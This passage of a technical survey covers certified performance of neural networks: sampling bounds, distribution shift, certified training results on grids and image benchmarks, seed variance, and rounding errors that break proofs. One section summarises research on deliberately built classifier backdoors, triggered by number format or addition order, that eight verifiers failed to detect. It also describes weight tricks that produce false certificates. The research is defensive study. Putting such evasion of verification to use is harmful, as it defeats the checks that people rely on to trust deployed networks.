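Suppose 2,730 of 3,000 sampled inputs fall inside the region covered by the proof, and the network is wrong on 7 of the other 270. With 95% confidence for each estimate, at most 9.9% of inputs fall outside the region, and the error rate there is at most 4.8%. The overall error rate is therefore at most 0.48%, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. Testing all 3,000 inputs without the proof, and finding the same 7 errors, would give an upper bound of 0.44% at 95% confidence. The proof doesn't tighten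 the bound, but it reduces the number of inputs someone has to label from 3,000 to 270.

An engineer can use that saving to collect more inputs. Of 30,000 unlabelled inputs, about 3,000 would fall outside the region and need labels. The proof covers the other 27,000, so if the network gets all 3,000 right, the result counts as 30,000 successes. This gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% from 3,000 labels without a proof. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would still require three billion sampled inputs, unless something other than sampling shows how rarely inputs fall outside the region.

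Walker and Lomuscio instead use the region to tighten a standard bound on the error rate. In their example, with 5 errors in 100 tests, a region that holds 21% of inputs halves the margin and lowers the bound from about 17% to 11%. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound, 10.2%, without any verification. Their general formula is also unsafe as it stands, because its proof leaves out the samples inside the region, and those samples lower the measured error. For a network that is right on half of all inputs and wrong on the other half, the formula fails about nine times as often as its stated confidence of 99.9999% allows when the sample is large.

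If the input distribution is known as a formula, a verifier can bound the failure rate without sampling. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the input space into boxes and prove as many as possible safe or unsafe. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the failure rate, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. On a set of problems for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, computing the bounds took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. The bounds hold with certainty for the given distribution, but someone still has to show that inputs in operation follow it.

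### When operation no longer resembles the sample

Every sampling guarantee so far assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates don't cover a change in the monitored model, its settings, its instructions or the prompts it receives. A chatbot operator may change several of these in a month.

ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes, illustrates the risk. With the same DINOv2 features, the nearest-neighbour error was 37.5% on the new photographs, far above the 23.1% certified on the old ones. Some of the increase probably comes from having fewer labelled examples to compare with, so it does not measure the effect of the shift alone. Göring and colleagues computed a new certificate, 43.0%, from new labels, although they describe the original as extending to the new data. The smaller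 test set explains the new certificate's wider margin better than the harder setting they cite, since their formula gives almost the same margin for 2,000 images, a fifth of ImageNet-V2.

An error bound certified on past inputs can be adjusted for a limited change in the mix of inputs. If no kind of input becomes more than W times as common, the error rate is at most W times the old bound, so with W = 5 a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. No finite W covers kinds of input that never occurred before. If 2% of future inputs show snow and the sample contained none, the network could be wrong on all of them, and the bound rises to 2.1%.

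Unlabelled inputs help to estimate such changes, but they can't show whether the correct output for a given input has changed. On the wet road from the first section, cars may drive at the same speeds as before while their stopping distances grow by a tenth. A monitor that compares only speeds would miss this change. Peper and colleagues' check for new environments, described in the previous section, avoids this problem by comparing estimates with the true state, but that comparison requires labels.

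If correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, conformal prediction can adapt by raising its threshold by 0.95 of a small step after every miss and lowering it by 0.05 of that step after every success. The threshold stays within fixed limits because a very high one includes every class and can't miss, while a very low one includes none and always misses. The increases and decreases must therefore nearly cancel over time, which happens only if about one prediction in twenty is a miss. This holds however the inputs change, but only as a long-run average, so the misses may all come in one short period, such as the first hour of snow.

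In a closed loop, putting the network into service can itself shift the distribution of its inputs. A sample recorded while people drove contains the positions human drivers reach. Once the network steers, its errors take the car to other positions, so the engineer has to collect the sample with that network in control, and collect it again after changing the network.

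## Training a network to minimise a proved bound

An engineer who finds a proved bound too large can use the verifier's results to train a network with a smaller one. A proof that the finished network's output stays within a limit for every input in the domain holds regardless of how the engineer trained or chose the network. A statistical bound, however, has to be corrected if the engineer chose the network by its score on the test set, as the last section described.

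Ordinary training lowers the average loss on a sample, but a proof fails if the network violates the property at even one input. Randomly sampled training data are therefore not enough, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier that won the 2026 competition. Engineers can add the verifier's counterexamples to the data, solve an exact verification problem at each training step, or differentiate a proved bound and minimise it directly.

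### Retraining on counterexamples

In the simplest method, the verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and the engineer adds that input to the training data with the correct output and retrains the network. These steps repeat until the verifier proves the property. The 2019 study of grid classifiers did one round of this, retraining a network on 1,152 misclassified states.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) alternates between training and verifying controllers. Each controller has a second network whose output must satisfy certain inequalities in every state. If it does, the controller is safe relative to the environment model. The two networks are trained together until their loss is zero, and then a sound and complete verifier searches for violations. For each violation, the program adds several nearby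 points to the data before training resumes, so that the networks change their behaviour throughout the neighbourhood instead of just memorising one point.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that such a loop must end for linear models and for single ReLU units. It can run forever for ReLU networks with an unbounded input domain, or in general if the verifier may return any counterexample. For ReLU networks on a bounded domain, a case that includes local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties, it is not known whether the loop must end.

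The loop can fail to end even when we train only a single number, θ. Suppose we want the smallest θ that is at least x for every x from 0 to 1. We start with θ = 0, the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.5, and retraining sets θ to 0.5. The verifier then returns 0.75, then 0.875, each time halfway between θ and 1. θ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the property never holds. A verifier that always returns the worst counterexample would return x = 1 first, and the loop would end after one retraining step.

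In experiments on ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, however, Boetius and colleagues found that repair was consistently faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample. Using the worst counterexample often saved a few repair rounds, but finding it usually took longer than those rounds would have.

### Solving for the worst case during training

Counterexamples improve the network one input at a time. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, instead put the worst case itself into the training loss. Their networks predict the cheapest generator outputs for a grid, like those for which Venzke and colleagues had computed exact worst cases after training. The new loss is

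Λ₀ · (average error on the training data) + Λ₁ · (largest breach of a generator limit)

where Λ₀ and Λ₁ are chosen weights. A solver finds the largest breach over the whole input domain with the mixed-integer encoding, so the second term doesn't depend on which demands happen to be in the data.

Training also requires knowing how the largest breach changes with each of the network's weights, but a program with on-off variables has no convenient derivative. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis therefore solve the program once to find which ReLUs are on at the worst input, then fix each ReLU as on or off accordingly. The remaining problem is linear, and standard software can differentiate its solution.

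The two-generator network from the section on governing equations is small enough to follow such a step. It runs generator B at ReLU(w·(d − 90)) megawatts for a demand d, with w = 0.8, and generator A supplies the rest. A's limit is 100 MW. The largest breach occurs at a demand of 150 MW, where the ReLU is on, so the breach is

150 − w·(150 − 90) − 100 = 50 − 60w

This is 2 MW, and its derivative with respect to w is −60, so raising w by 1/30 removes the breach. But at a demand of 100 MW, where B should be off, B now runs at 8.3 MW instead of 8. The worst excess cost rises from €160 to €167 per hour because the loss penalised breaches but not cost.

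Fixing the ReLUs assumes that a small change in the weights doesn't switch any ReLU on or off at the worst input. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis justify this assumption by the trained networks' good performance. If it fails, a training step may go in the wrong direction, but a final certificate is still valid if the solver computes it afresh for the finished network.

The main drawback is that every step requires solving a mixed-integer program. To save time, the method first trains on the average error alone and leaves out line limits. A faster variant starts from a fully trained network. The tests covered grids with 39 to 162 buses. Giraud and colleagues, a group that includes both researchers, later judged the approach too slow for large networks.

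### Differentiating the bound

Bound propagation computes a bound from the weights by additions, multiplications and maxima, without a solver, so the software that trains the network can also differentiate the bound. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) describes certified training as using such over-approximations to minimise a sound bound on the worst-case loss.

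For a classifier, the worst-case loss at a labelled input is the largest loss L anywhere in the ball around it. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so certified training replaces it with an upper bound:

max L(f(x′), y) ≤ L(worst-case scores, y), over all x′ within ε of x

The worst-case scores combine the lowest score the right class y could get in the ball with the highest score each other class could get. Suppose there are only two classes, and intervals show that the right one scores at least 1.0 and the other at most 0.5. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss anywhere in the ball is then at most ln(1 + e^(0.5 − 1.0)), or about 0.47. The true maximum may be smaller, since the two extreme scores may belong to different inputs.

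The same idea works for limits on an output. Suppose a network sets a generator's output from a demand d between 0 and 1, and the output has to stay between 0 and 1. The network computes

a·ReLU(d) − b·ReLU(d), with a = 3 and b = 1.5

This equals 1.5d, so the true breach is 0.5, at full demand. Intervals treat the two terms as unrelated. The first lies in [0, 3] and the second in [0, 1.5], so the proved output range is [−1.5, 3]. That is 2 above the upper limit and 1.5 below the lower one, a total proved breach of

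P = (a − 1) + b = 3.5

The derivative of P is 1 with respect to both a and b. A training step of size 0.5 therefore lowers each by 0.5, until b reaches zero:

| Step | a | b | Network computes | Proved breach | True breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5d | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5d | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5d | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | d | 0 | 0 |

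The first three steps don't change the network's output for any demand. They only remove the cancellation between the two terms, which interval arithmetic can't account for. Only the fourth step makes the network behave better. The bound can therefore fall because the proof became easier, because the network's behaviour improved, or both.

Because intervals lose more precision with every layer, certified training usually starts with a tiny ball around each input and widens it gradually.

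If a property has to hold over a whole domain, the training data can be regions instead of points. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes a data set of regions that cover the domain. Training minimises the proved bound on these regions and splits some of them into smaller ones, much as branch and bound does. The loss can also include counterexamples. Networks trained this way can be much easier to verify.

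### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Early work on certified training found, surprisingly, that tighter bounds trained worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with each of five relaxations, using bounds that covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how much it could prove about an ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

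| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox improves on intervals by tracking exact formulas through every ReLU that is certainly on or off. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the last. DeepZ and CROWN use straight lines throughout.

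Jovanović and colleagues proved that with a perfect training algorithm, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse than a looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so on any network it certifies every image that intervals certify. Good networks for hBox therefore existed, but training with hBox didn't produce them.

One reason is that some bounds can jump when a network's parameters change slightly. CROWN bounds an undecided ReLU from below by either 0 or its input z, depending on which side of zero the input's range extends further. Take the stopping-distance network from the first section, ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. The second unit's input ranges from −1 to 1. Because this range extends equally far on both sides, CROWN uses 0, which gives an exact lower bound of 0 on the network's output. If training changes the constant from −1 to −0.999, the range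 becomes −0.999 to 1.001. CROWN switches to z, and the lower bound drops to −1.998, although the network's true minimum is still 0. The jump can't be predicted from the derivative before it. Intervals give a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

The other reason is sensitivity. The upper line in CROWN and DeepZ has slope u/(u − l), where l and u are bounds that depend on the weights of earlier layers. This makes the final bound a complicated function of all the weights, and its derivative predicts its change well only for very small steps. DeepZ has this problem even though it has no jumps. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the relaxations and found that improving one of these properties often made another worse.

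### How good certified training is in 2026

The best methods still build on intervals, but combine them with attacks, which search the ball for a point with a high loss. SABR applies intervals to a smaller box around such a point. MTL-IBP adds the proved loss for the whole ball to the loss at the attacked point, with weights α and 1 − α. Neither combination gives a proved bound for the whole ball, so a verifier has to produce the certificates after training.

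All these methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Earlier papers usually compared one setting per method, so the result depended on how well the researchers had tuned each method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for settings automatically in three runs of 100 trials. They kept the settings that no other setting beat on both kinds of accuracy, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image to certify the resulting networks.

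The table compares some of the results with those of CTBench, a benchmark study from 2025. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. A radius of 2/255 means each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2.

| Images and radius | Method | CTBench | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
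| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by almost nine points, so part of the apparent progress since then came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned old ones. At the radius of 8/255, the newer methods certify no more images than plain intervals do, and the networks misclassify almost half of the unaltered photographs. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so for most uses this is a very large loss of accuracy to accept in exchange for a certificate.

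Even these figures are probably too high for new images. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, the results on the test images were almost always worse. Part of the drop may be because setting those images aside left fewer to train on. Choosing settings on the test images affects the estimate of how many new images would get a proof, but the proofs for the test images remain valid.

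Cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 comparison unchanged and reduced the total time for SABR at the smaller radius from 1,585 hours to 227. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that are quick to verify, rather than running verification for longer to prove a few more cases.

### Variation between random seeds

Training starts from random weights, and a different random seed gives a different network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports how much the seed can affect proved robustness. The study used ten small networks trained on the MNIST digits, identical except for the seed, and training stopped when each reached 99.4% accuracy. α,β-CROWN then had five minutes per image to prove each network locally robust around the same 100 test images.

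The ten networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points and the best and worst networks differed by about 83 points. For ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

The study compares these figures with eleven papers that report improvements in certified robustness, none larger than 9.85 points, and concludes that such improvements are likely unconvincing. This doesn't follow, because the ten networks had ordinary training, while the eleven papers are about methods that make networks more robust. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their certified training with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points. That casts doubt on a gain of half a point, but not on one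 of eight. Some of the variation in the ten networks may also come from the difficulty of the proofs, since a robust network counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time.

An engineer might train ten networks and keep the one with the most certified images. The study tested whether the same networks would do well on different images by splitting its 100 images into halves. For the digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For Mars frost, the correlation fell to 0.31 at one radius. The small number of images may explain much of that, because a certified share of 62% measured on 50 images varies by about 7 points from chance alone, more than the 5.9 points by which the ten networks differed. Every proof for the chosen network remains valid, but estimating how often it would be robust on other images requires a fresh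 sample.

### Training a grid network on its proved breaches

Giraud and colleagues used certified training for networks that choose generator outputs under the quadratic AC equations, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They compared two designs. A power network predicts the output and voltage of each generator, and a conventional solver computes the rest of the grid's state. A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas convert these voltages into currents and powers. Bound propagation can be applied to the formulas but not to the solver, so limits on line flows can be proved only for the voltage network.

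The training loss is

base loss + Λ · (sum, over the kinds of limit, of the average proved breach)

The base loss includes the prediction error and any breaches at the training points. For the voltage network, these are breaches of the limits on voltages, line currents, and the generators' active and reactive power. CROWN computes each proved breach over the whole input domain, where each load ranges from 60% to 100% of its nominal size.

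CROWN works with straight lines, so the curved parts of the formulas need linear bounds. The size of a voltage with real part p and imaginary part q is √(p² + q²). Ignoring signs, it lies between

max(p, q, (p + q)/√2) and max(p, q) + (√2 − 1)·min(p, q)

For p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the true size is 1 and the bounds are 0.99 and 1.05. The error is never more than about 8% either way.

Giraud and colleagues use the McCormick relaxation to bound the products of voltage and current that give the power. It encloses the product of two variables with known ranges between four planes. At the midpoint of both ranges, each plane differs from the true product by a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. If the voltage range is 0.2 wide and the current range is 2 wide, the error is 0.1. Halving both widths reduces it to 0.025.

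The training schedule uses this. For the first 50 passes through the data, the network trains on the base loss alone. From pass 50, the loss includes the proved breaches of voltage and current limits, which narrows the ranges that enter the products. The generators' proved breaches are added at pass 300, when their bounds are tight enough to be useful. The program then recomputes the relaxations every 50 passes. After 500 of the 1,000 passes, it sets half the weights to zero, which also makes verification easier. The ordinarily trained networks get the same pruning.

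For the final certificate, α,β-CROWN works on the original quadratic formulas. It can only check whether a breach ever exceeds a given limit, so Giraud and colleagues find the bound by binary search. If the verifier proves that no breach exceeds the midpoint of the current range, the upper end moves down to the midpoint. If it finds a counterexample, the lower end moves up to the size of that breach. If it runs out of time, the lower end moves up to the midpoint and the upper end stays where it is.

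The last rule keeps the result sound, but the result can be far above the true worst case. Suppose the true worst breach is 1, but the verifier can prove only bounds of 5 or more in the time available. A search from 0 to 8 runs out of time at 4, proves 6 and 5, runs out of time again at 4.5, and finally reports a bound of about 5. The total time limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

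### Better behaviour or an easier proof

Certified training lowered every proved breach that Giraud and colleagues report for the voltage networks. The table gives the figure for ordinary training, then for certified training. The sampled figures are the largest breaches among 5,000 test states. All figures are per-unit, where 1 is the nominal voltage.

| Grid | Voltage, sampled | Voltage, proved | Line flow, sampled | Line flow, proved |
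|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 → 0.02 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 → 0.08 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.36 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 → 0.05 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

On the 793-bus grid, certified training took 28.3 hours, compared with 19.9 for ordinary training. On the 57-bus grid, the proof now rules out any line overload in the states the network predicts, a guarantee that an operator could not have given for the ordinary network.

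The sampled breaches did not fall in the same way. Across 16 comparisons between ordinary and certified training, which also cover active and reactive generator power, the largest sampled breach rose in nine, fell in five and stayed the same in two. For the 793-bus voltages, the true worst case lies between 0.01 and 53.0 for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the network with certified training, so the ordinary network's true worst case could be smaller.

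Much of the improvement probably resembles the first three steps in the example with a and b. Giraud and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' largest generator bounds mainly to loose relaxations and searches that ran out of time. For the ordinary network on the 793-bus grid, the proved bound on the breach of a generator's active power limits was 3,820, while the largest breach found by sampling was 0.75. Certified training reduced the bound to 4.66, but the largest sampled breach was almost unchanged at 0.76.

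The binary search could help to settle the matter, because every counterexample it finds is a breach that the network actually produces. If the counterexamples for the ordinary 793-bus network included a voltage breach above 0.35, its true worst case would be worse than the certified network's. The paper gives only the upper bounds.

On the largest grid, which has 793 buses, the network with the smaller proved bound also predicted the power delivered to each load less accurately. The average match fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Over the whole grid, both mismatches exceeded the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable, and the reactive power mismatch reached 2.5%. They conclude that the network learned the grid's permitted states more precisely and wasn't simply keeping away from the limits. The results for the 793-bus grid are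 evidence against this, because a network can stay within voltage limits more easily if its predictions don't have to deliver the right power. On the three smaller grids, the match per load changed by little more than one percentage point, and on the 300-bus grid it improved.

The voltage network is hard to certify partly because some lines have almost no resistance to flow. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50. The power network avoids this by having the solver compute the currents. After certified training, the proved bound on its breach of generator voltage limits was at most 0.10 on every grid and 0.00 on the 118-bus grid. The certificate doesn't cover the lines or any bus without a generator.

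A proved voltage breach of 0.35 is still large, since operators usually keep voltages within 5% to 10% of the nominal value. Part of the problem may be that the loss penalises the average breach, which one large breach can barely change when most of the others are small. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had a proved breach below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, while one generator had a proved breach of 10.8%. A penalty on the largest breach would target that generator directly. Giraud and colleagues also report no network trained with plain intervals, although training with them did better than training with CROWN in the 2021 comparison of digit classifiers.

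### A certificate about the training objective

In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) use "certificate" to mean evidence about the training itself. They want to know how far a network's training loss is above the lowest loss a network of the same design could reach on the same data. A flat training curve doesn't show this, because training may be stuck.

The method builds complete alternative networks, for example by refitting one block of layers, and computes the same loss for each. If the original network has a loss of 0.30 and an alternative has 0.22, the original is at least 0.08 above the minimum, which anyone can check by running the alternative.

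If none of the alternatives tried does better, a better one may still exist. Yeganegi and colleagues construct a ReLU network whose last layer is repeatedly optimal during training, although the network as a whole settles on a suboptimal solution. An upper limit on the gap between the solution reached and the best one also requires an argument that the attempts cover every direction in which the outputs could improve. In a test on an 18-layer image network with a known minimum, eight attempts covered all 240 directions under study, and the resulting limits were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap.

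The paradox of certified training has the same structure. Training with hBox could have produced the network that was trained with intervals, which has more certified images.

Even a perfect result of this kind would not bound a network's error on other inputs. The stopping-distance network, for example, has the lowest possible loss on the points 0, 1 and 2 but is wrong between them. Yeganegi and colleagues therefore require separate evidence for any conclusion about the network's intended task.

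### What a performance certificate must state

Because such different results have the same name, a performance certificate has to specify what it certifies. The right-hand column shows what the voltage bound for the 793-bus grid certifies.

| Item | What the certificate must state | Voltage bound on the 793-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which error or breach it bounds, in which units | Largest breach of a voltage limit, at most 0.35 of the nominal voltage |
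| Ground truth | The labels, equations or limits that define a correct output | The voltage limits of a published test grid |
| Input domain | Every input that the bound covers | Each load anywhere from 60% to 100% of its nominal size |
| Confidence | A proof, or a stated probability | A proof, if the verifier is sound and free of bugs |
| Network | The exact weights | One pruned voltage network with three layers of 250 units |

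The choice of quantity to bound matters especially when training minimises it, because the network may get worse in ways the quantity doesn't capture. Subtracting 0.125 from every output of the stopping-distance network halves its worst-case error, from 0.25 to 0.125. But the new network underestimates the model's stopping distance at speeds 0, 1 and 2, which the original never did. A certificate that states only the size of the error would make the new network look better, even though underestimating stopping distance is more dangerous.

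The ground truth and the domain used in the proof can differ from those used in training. Giraud and colleagues trained on demands in which loads tend to rise and fall together, while the proof covers demands in which each load varies independently. The certificate should state the domain of the proof.

For a statistical certificate, the engineer must report the confidence, such as 95%, and how many networks were compared on the same data. The number of networks can be left out if the formula already allows for the choice among them, as a PAC-Bayes bound does. If a certificate combines a proof with an estimate, as the one for the camera-based pose estimators does, the engineer should state which of its numbers are unproved.

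A network's design and training recipe don't identify it. In the MNIST study, ten runs of one recipe gave certified shares spanning about 83 percentage points. Yeganegi and colleagues store the network's full state, or everything needed to regenerate it, along with a hash. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a weight. Including the hash in the certificate lets a user check that their file is the one the verifier analysed.

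## Whether the certificate covers the running program and its real inputs

A matching hash shows that a user has the weights the verifier analysed, but not that the user's computer gets the same outputs from them. Most proofs treat weights, sums and products as exact real numbers, while computers round almost every result.

### When rounding breaks a proof

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for neural networks, has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. Hence

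(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

With real numbers both answers would be 1. With rounded numbers, the result depends on the order of the operations.

This can make a correct proof worthless. Suppose a network should return its input x, for x between 0 and 2, and computes

g(x) = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸

In real arithmetic g(x) = x, so a verifier can prove a worst-case error of zero. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the program outputs 0 for every x in the domain, and its worst-case error is 2. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, the same program is accurate to about a hundred-millionth.

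Many verifiers round their own bounds outward so that the bounds hold for the real-number network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) asked whether such bounds also hold for the running program. They built several versions of a digit classifier, each with a hidden unit much like the sum above. The unit's value depends on the number format or the order of the additions, and one of its values activates a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. Each version classifies 98.11% of the test digits correctly when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active.

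The order of additions depends on details that few engineers would list in a certificate. Szász and colleagues ran their networks in all eight combinations of two software libraries, two processor types (ordinary and graphics), and two batch sizes (one and ten images). With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time.

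They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, part of the method behind the 2026 competition winner. All ten missed the backdoor that reacts to the number format. They also missed a backdoor whose unit adds 512 ones, adds 2²⁴, and then subtracts 2²⁴. In that order the result is 512, which is also the exact answer. If the program starts with 2²⁴ instead, rounding discards each 1 that follows, and the result is 0. A verifier that adds in the listed order gets a bound that contains 512 but not 0.

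None of the eight settings used an order that activates this last backdoor, so the result shows a gap in the proofs rather than a failure on those machines. The other backdoors became active in at least one setting. All ten configurations detected the easiest of them, and four detected a harder one. Szász and colleagues attribute the four detections of the harder one to luck, because they prove that the methods used give no guarantee.

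### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Those networks were sabotaged on purpose, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how rounding affects certificates for ordinary networks. It started with a robustness certifier that is formally verified and makes no rounding errors of its own, but assumes that the network makes none either.

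For each of three image classifiers, Murray found 30 counterexamples to the certifier's guarantee, each a pair of inputs that were certified to get the same answer but got different answers from the 32-bit program. The inputs in each pair were at most about 0.000002 apart, while the radii people normally certify for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. A search at those radii around every certified test image found no counterexamples. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem for honestly trained 32-bit networks, although a search can't prove that no counterexample exists.

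Murray next changed the weights of the digit classifier using the trick from g(x), adding a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The altered network classified 98.33% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For an altered network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. An engineer who gets the weights from someone else therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than one who trained the network.

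### Bounds that include rounding

One remedy is to make the program predictable. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the running program if it always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Adding these numbers is exact as long as they stay in range, so the order doesn't affect the result.

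Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding to the certificate. The original method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the winning class's lead can change per unit change in the input. If the lead is larger than L·ε, no input within ε of the original can change the answer. With a lead of 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.2, the lead can fall by at most 0.4, so it stays at or above 0.1 and the certificate holds.

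The rounded program has no such constant, because rounding can make its output jump however close two inputs are. Murray's argument therefore passes through the real-number network:

1. The program reports a lead of 0.5 at the certified input. If rounding can change this lead by at most 0.03, the exact lead is at least 0.47.
2. Anywhere within ε, the exact lead is at least 0.47 − 0.4 = 0.07.
3. If rounding can change the lead by at most 0.03 there too, the program's lead is at least 0.04, and its answer stays the same.

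With rounding limits of 0.06 instead of 0.03, the last figure would be −0.02 and the certifier would not issue a certificate. Murray finds the limits by tracking the largest possible rounding error through the network layer by layer, and also proves that no number grows too large for the format. The limits hold for any order of addition within a layer, so they cover the kind of change that activated the order-dependent backdoors, but the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one fixed order.

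The resulting certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and issued none at all for the altered networks at the normal radii. The table gives the share of test inputs it certified for four of the six ordinary networks. The last column shows the results when the certifier also runs a 64-bit copy of the network on each test input and uses the measured difference to tighten the limits.

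| Data | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, but the EMNIST network loses 1.2 percentage points and the CIFAR-10 network loses 27.2. The allowance grows with the ratio of the input's size to the certified radius, which is about six times as high for CIFAR-10. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory and time.

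Most of what remains to be trusted is software. The proof checker Rocq verified the theory, but the certifier is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. The theory also assumes that the processor rounds by the standard rules. Murray ran the networks in a plain single-threaded program because the common library TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. An extension of the theory covers that case, but it has no machine-checked proof. The theory does not cover graphics-processor routines that merge several operations into one.

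Murray describes DeepPoly, an older method, as also sound for floating-point execution. But DeepPoly missed two of the backdoors from Szász and colleagues, so this claim can hold only for the number format and order of addition that the tool assumes.

### One definition for the proof and the program

Like rounding, converting a network between formats can change the function it computes, so a proof about one version may not hold for another. An engineer typically trains a network in PyTorch, exports it to an exchange format called ONNX, and gives the exported file to a verifier. Suppose a program processes three inputs at once through a network with three outputs. The results form a three-by-three table, and the program should add a separate constant to each column. If it adds the constants to the rows instead, the table still has the right shape and no error message appears.

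*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate versions of the network by defining it once, in the proof language Lean. Running the network, computing its derivatives and bounding its outputs all use this definition. It also fixes which dimension each constant belongs to. An outside solver may search for a bound, but Lean rechecks the result, so a bug in the solver can't produce a false proof.

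Lean has checked three main parts of this system:

- The program that computes derivatives is correct for the supported operations.
- Interval bounds contain every output of the network as defined.
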